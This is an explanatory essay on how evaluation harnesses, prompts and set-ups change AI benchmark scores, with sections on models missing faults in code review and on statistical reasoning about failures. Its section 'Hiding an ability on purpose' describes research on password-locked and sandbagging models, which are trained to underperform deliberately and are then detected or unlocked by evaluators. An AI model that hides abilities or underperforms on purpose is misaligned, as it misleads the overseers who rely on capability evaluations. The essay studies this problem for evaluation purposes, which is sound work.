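Both harnesses present the same games, but they differ in how much of the game's history they give the model. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send it the history before each move. The Standard harness sends the earlier screens and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest turns, though it invites the model to write down information to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker, which for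 Astra preserve the private reasoning and replace old turns with a summary.

In the Standard harness, a model might work out on move 40 that red blocks open doors and lose the idea by move 41 because it didn't write it down. More reasoning didn't make up for this. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, and the Adapter run cost less.

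OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old turns raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that a test without these features is a poor measure of how its models perform in real use, because it trains them with both features and uses both in its own products.

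### Which score measures the model

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the model's 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Many news reports then compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too, and says the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

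ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and provides all the information needed to solve each game. It thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But it now reports both scores, which, according to its testing policy, measure different things. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general features that any customer can use.

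A harness can do part of the problem-solving. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) argues that if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the harness for every new task, it is the engineer who has learned something. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% before, cleared every level. How much credit Opus deserves depends on what Nvidia's engineers put into the harness. *Schema* (2026) compares harnesses on the public games and concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments.

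The Adapter gives Astra no information about the games. It only lets the model keep its thoughts from one move to the next, as the human players could. The 99.9% figure is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% figure measures how well it plays when it must also decide what to write down, a skill that a customer with a simple harness would depend on.

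### When forgetting matters

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested how much a model's performance suffers when the harness deletes old turns. In each trial, GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive model, was given a fact early on and needed it later to choose among ten options. Luna was right in all 200 trials with the full history, and in all 200 when the harness deleted old turns but let it look the fact up again. When old turns were deleted and Luna couldn't look the fact up, it was right in 15 of 200, about as often as by guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, except that it declined to choose when the fact was unavailable.

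Inviting Luna to take notes raised its score only slightly, to 28.5%. Luna recorded the fact in only 21.5% of the trials, though it used the fact in all of those. The harness deleted the information, but Luna had also usually failed to save it when given the chance.

Lencevicius then changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one part at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The average score was 9 in the Standard harness and 72 in the Adapter. Summarising old turns instead of deleting them raised the Standard score to 63, without restoring any private reasoning. This suggests that deleting old turns caused most of the gap. But the score fell to 36 when Lencevicius also removed the invitation to take notes. On one game, the same set-up scored 58 in one run and 18 in another. Lencevicius doesn't consider the result very firm, because only one run per game was counted.

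### Faults that models explain when asked

A model can also fail to apply relevant knowledge that is in its prompt or its training. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a practitioner describes more than 3,000 trials in which five leading models wrote code for ten common jobs and then reviewed it. The models mentioned the critical fault in 13% of the open-ended reviews, but explained it every time the practitioner asked what would happen in a particular situation.

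One job was a program that runs scheduled tasks, such as processing payments. The models added a lock to stop two parts of the program from interfering with each other. But the lock works only within one copy of the program, so if a company runs two copies, its customers pay twice. Four of the models never mentioned this in their reviews, and the fifth did 8% of the time, but all five explained it when asked what would happen with two copies running. An agent at the online shop might also have explained the race condition if someone had asked what happens when two requests use the same basket.

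The result is self-published, and the questions nearly give away the answers, since an engineer who knows to ask about two copies has almost found the fault already. The practitioner concedes that anyone would expect some gap, but thinks few would expect one this wide.

A fair test must also include the same questions about sound code, since a model that always reports a fault would catch every real one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs have a certain fault, and that a model reports it in all 50 and also in 20% of the sound programs. Only 21% of its 240 reports would be correct.

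When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents made many more repairs. This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge, because the message did not suggest where to look. Yet models did little better than chance when simply asked to review finished code. Models therefore seem to know more than an open-ended review shows, but they would find less on their own than when a question names the situation.

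### Changing the harness in programming

Set-up matters in programming too. Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped 20 percentage points more of the crashes in C and C++ code when it had exact build instructions. Agents in the simulated company passed more tests when they didn't have to collect requirements from colleagues. But an agent that forgets what a function does can reopen the file, so a harness that loses earlier context should do less harm in programming than in ARC-AGI-3's games.

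Cuadron and Gupta reran four models on their 20-request chains in three other harnesses: Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. No model completed more chains than it had in the main experiment's simple harness, and often they completed fewer. They failed at largely the same requests. This is good evidence that the original harness wasn't to blame, but it doesn't rule out that a different kind of harness would do better. All of these harnesses leave the agent to judge its own work, while one with an independent check could send it the message that helped.

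*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using results that developers had submitted to the public leaderboard. Within one harness, SWE-agent, changing the model changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Two harnesses running the same model differed by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the harness matters less with each generation of models.

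The decline is less regular than these three numbers make it look. Claude Sonnet 4 did ten points better in a third harness than in SWE-agent, and the Opus figure compares a different pair of harnesses than the other two figures do. The study also has only one run per task. Its data on individual tasks are more convincing. The two agents that used Opus 4.5 both succeeded or both failed on 93% of the tasks. With success rates of about 79% each, they would have agreed on only about 67% if their successes had been unrelated. Changing the harness therefore had little effect on which tasks Opus could do.

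Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found far larger effects when they tried four models in each of four harnesses. The table shows two of the models on 45 software repairs and on LOCA-Bench, a test of long tasks:

| Model | Repairs, OpenCode | Repairs, Codex CLI | Long tasks, OpenCode | Long tasks, Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 87.0% |
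| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 36.1% | 31.0% | 50.7% |

Which model did better on the repairs depended on the harness. MiniMax scored close to GPT-5.5's 65.6% in OpenCode, but less than half of that in Codex. No harness was best for everything, since MiniMax did worse in OpenCode than in Codex on the long tasks.

A bad match between model and harness can also leave no obvious sign. On a test of office work spanning several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 out of 100 in Codex and 70 in OpenCode. All 400 runs in Codex ended normally, so a tester who used only that harness could easily have concluded that Kimi couldn't do the work.

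These findings are compatible if an unsuitable harness can hide much of a model's ability but switching between suitable harnesses makes little difference. Developers seldom submit badly matched models and harnesses to leaderboards, so Mehtiyev and Assunção would have seen few such pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination, mostly with models weaker than the leading ones. The choice of harness can still matter on leaderboards. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) looked at 20 models with at least three entries each on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that a typical model scored 13.6 points higher with its best harness than with its worst.

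### The right file and the wrong repair

An engineer writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) tested whether coding agents fail mainly because they can't find the relevant code. The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine real bug reports from Kubernetes, a program with millions of lines of code that runs other software across many computers. The agents could see the code through a search index, a full copy, or both. They often found the right files but still produced incomplete repairs.

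In one case, the correct fix required a function to pass a certain error on unchanged and the code that called it to tolerate that error. In all three set-ups, the agent suppressed the error inside the function instead. In another case, an agent corrected only one of two places that sorted the same kind of list. All three set-ups did well when the report specified the exact file, function and expected behaviour.

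This was a small experiment, with one model and a five-minute limit. The engineer judged each patch against a repair that was still under discussion, and other repairs may have been acceptable. The engineer concludes that workflow matters more than the choice of model, but testing one model can't show that.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern in 12 tasks that required changing at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour, but none of the 19 agents solved any of them. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the 12 tasks.

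In one of these tasks, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, doubled a chart's resolution on high-resolution screens and saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the chart. The developers fixed this by adding three lines to the code that saves charts. The agent instead changed four files of display code to prevent the doubling in the first place. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about where a repair belongs or how far it should reach. OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests among the tasks that models often fail, so some of these failures may have another cause. A lack of ability explains the rest better than a lack of information does.

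### Hiding an ability on purpose

When an evaluator can't get a model to do something, the ability may be missing, or the evaluator's methods may be too weak to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could work out how much of the ability a method had recovered:

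share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

Suppose a model scores 10% when locked and 50% with the password. A better prompt that raises the locked score to 14% recovers a tenth of the hidden ability, and further training that raises it to 46% recovers nine tenths.

Training on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover the whole ability. Training on one hidden skill often unlocked others too, even some locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked even when the researchers had no good examples and could only score the model's answers, but it was less reliable than training with good examples. Evaluators may lack such examples if a model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

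Later researchers hid models' abilities in ways that were harder to undo. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues found that prompts could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but that only further training worked against their strongest method of hiding coding ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately and another tried to detect them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct example consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

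That complication affects any attempt to diagnose a failure through training, because training may teach the ability instead of revealing it. Researchers can check for this by training a model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If a few examples raise the original model's score from 10% to 46% and the comparison model's only from 10% to 12%, the original model probably had most of the skill already. Artificial locks are also an imperfect guide to ordinary failures. A coding agent that omits a load test isn't following a trained rule to act like a weaker model, so methods that undo such a rule may not correct the omission.

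### Why success and failure differ as evidence

Let p(h) be a model's chance of success in set-up h, which includes the harness, the prompt, the information and the budget. Capability, in the sense of what the model can do under the best conditions, is then

C = the largest value of p(h) over all possible set-ups.

A good result in one set-up proves that C is at least that high, but a bad result doesn't prove that C is low, because another set-up might do better and nobody can try them all. Astra's score of 62.7% didn't rule out an ability to score 99.9%, and Kimi's score of 12 didn't rule out an ability to score 70.

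A model's success on a task shows that it can do the task only if it worked out the solution itself. The success doesn't count if the model recalled the official patch, found the answer in a file, made a lucky guess or used a harness that contained the solution. Even one valid success doesn't show that the model will do the task reliably.

Failures still count as evidence, and they count for more when the set-ups differ. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks an ability. If the model has it, each set-up has a 60% chance of bringing it out, independently of the others. After three failures, the probability that the model has the ability falls to

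0.4³ / (1 + 0.4³) ≈ 6%.

But the set-ups may share a weakness, such as leaving out a tool the model needs. If there is a 10% chance that none of them could reveal the ability, the figure after three failures is about 14%. It never falls below 9%, however many more set-ups of the same kind the evaluator tries.

Within a single set-up, evaluators can put a limit on the chance of success. After n failures and no successes, they can say with 95% confidence that p(h) is below

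1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n when n is large. Eight failures, like Astra's on some of the chains, leave room for a success rate of up to 31%, while a hundred failures reduce this to 3%. No such formula covers the set-ups that nobody has tried, because evaluators don't choose set-ups at random.

Evaluators deal with that remaining doubt in less exact ways. They can add tools, raise the budget and train the model on good examples. They can also count every failure with an easy fix as a success. A model that solved 40 of 100 tasks and failed 15 others because of broken tools would then score 55%, which is a more cautious estimate for a safety decision. Because better methods keep appearing, Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy also called for a new assessment once six months of training and elicitation improvements had accumulated.

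The shop's engineer has an easier decision than a safety evaluator because she doesn't need to know whether any set-up would have let the agent find the race condition. If the agent keeps failing in every set-up she can reasonably provide, she should repair the server herself.
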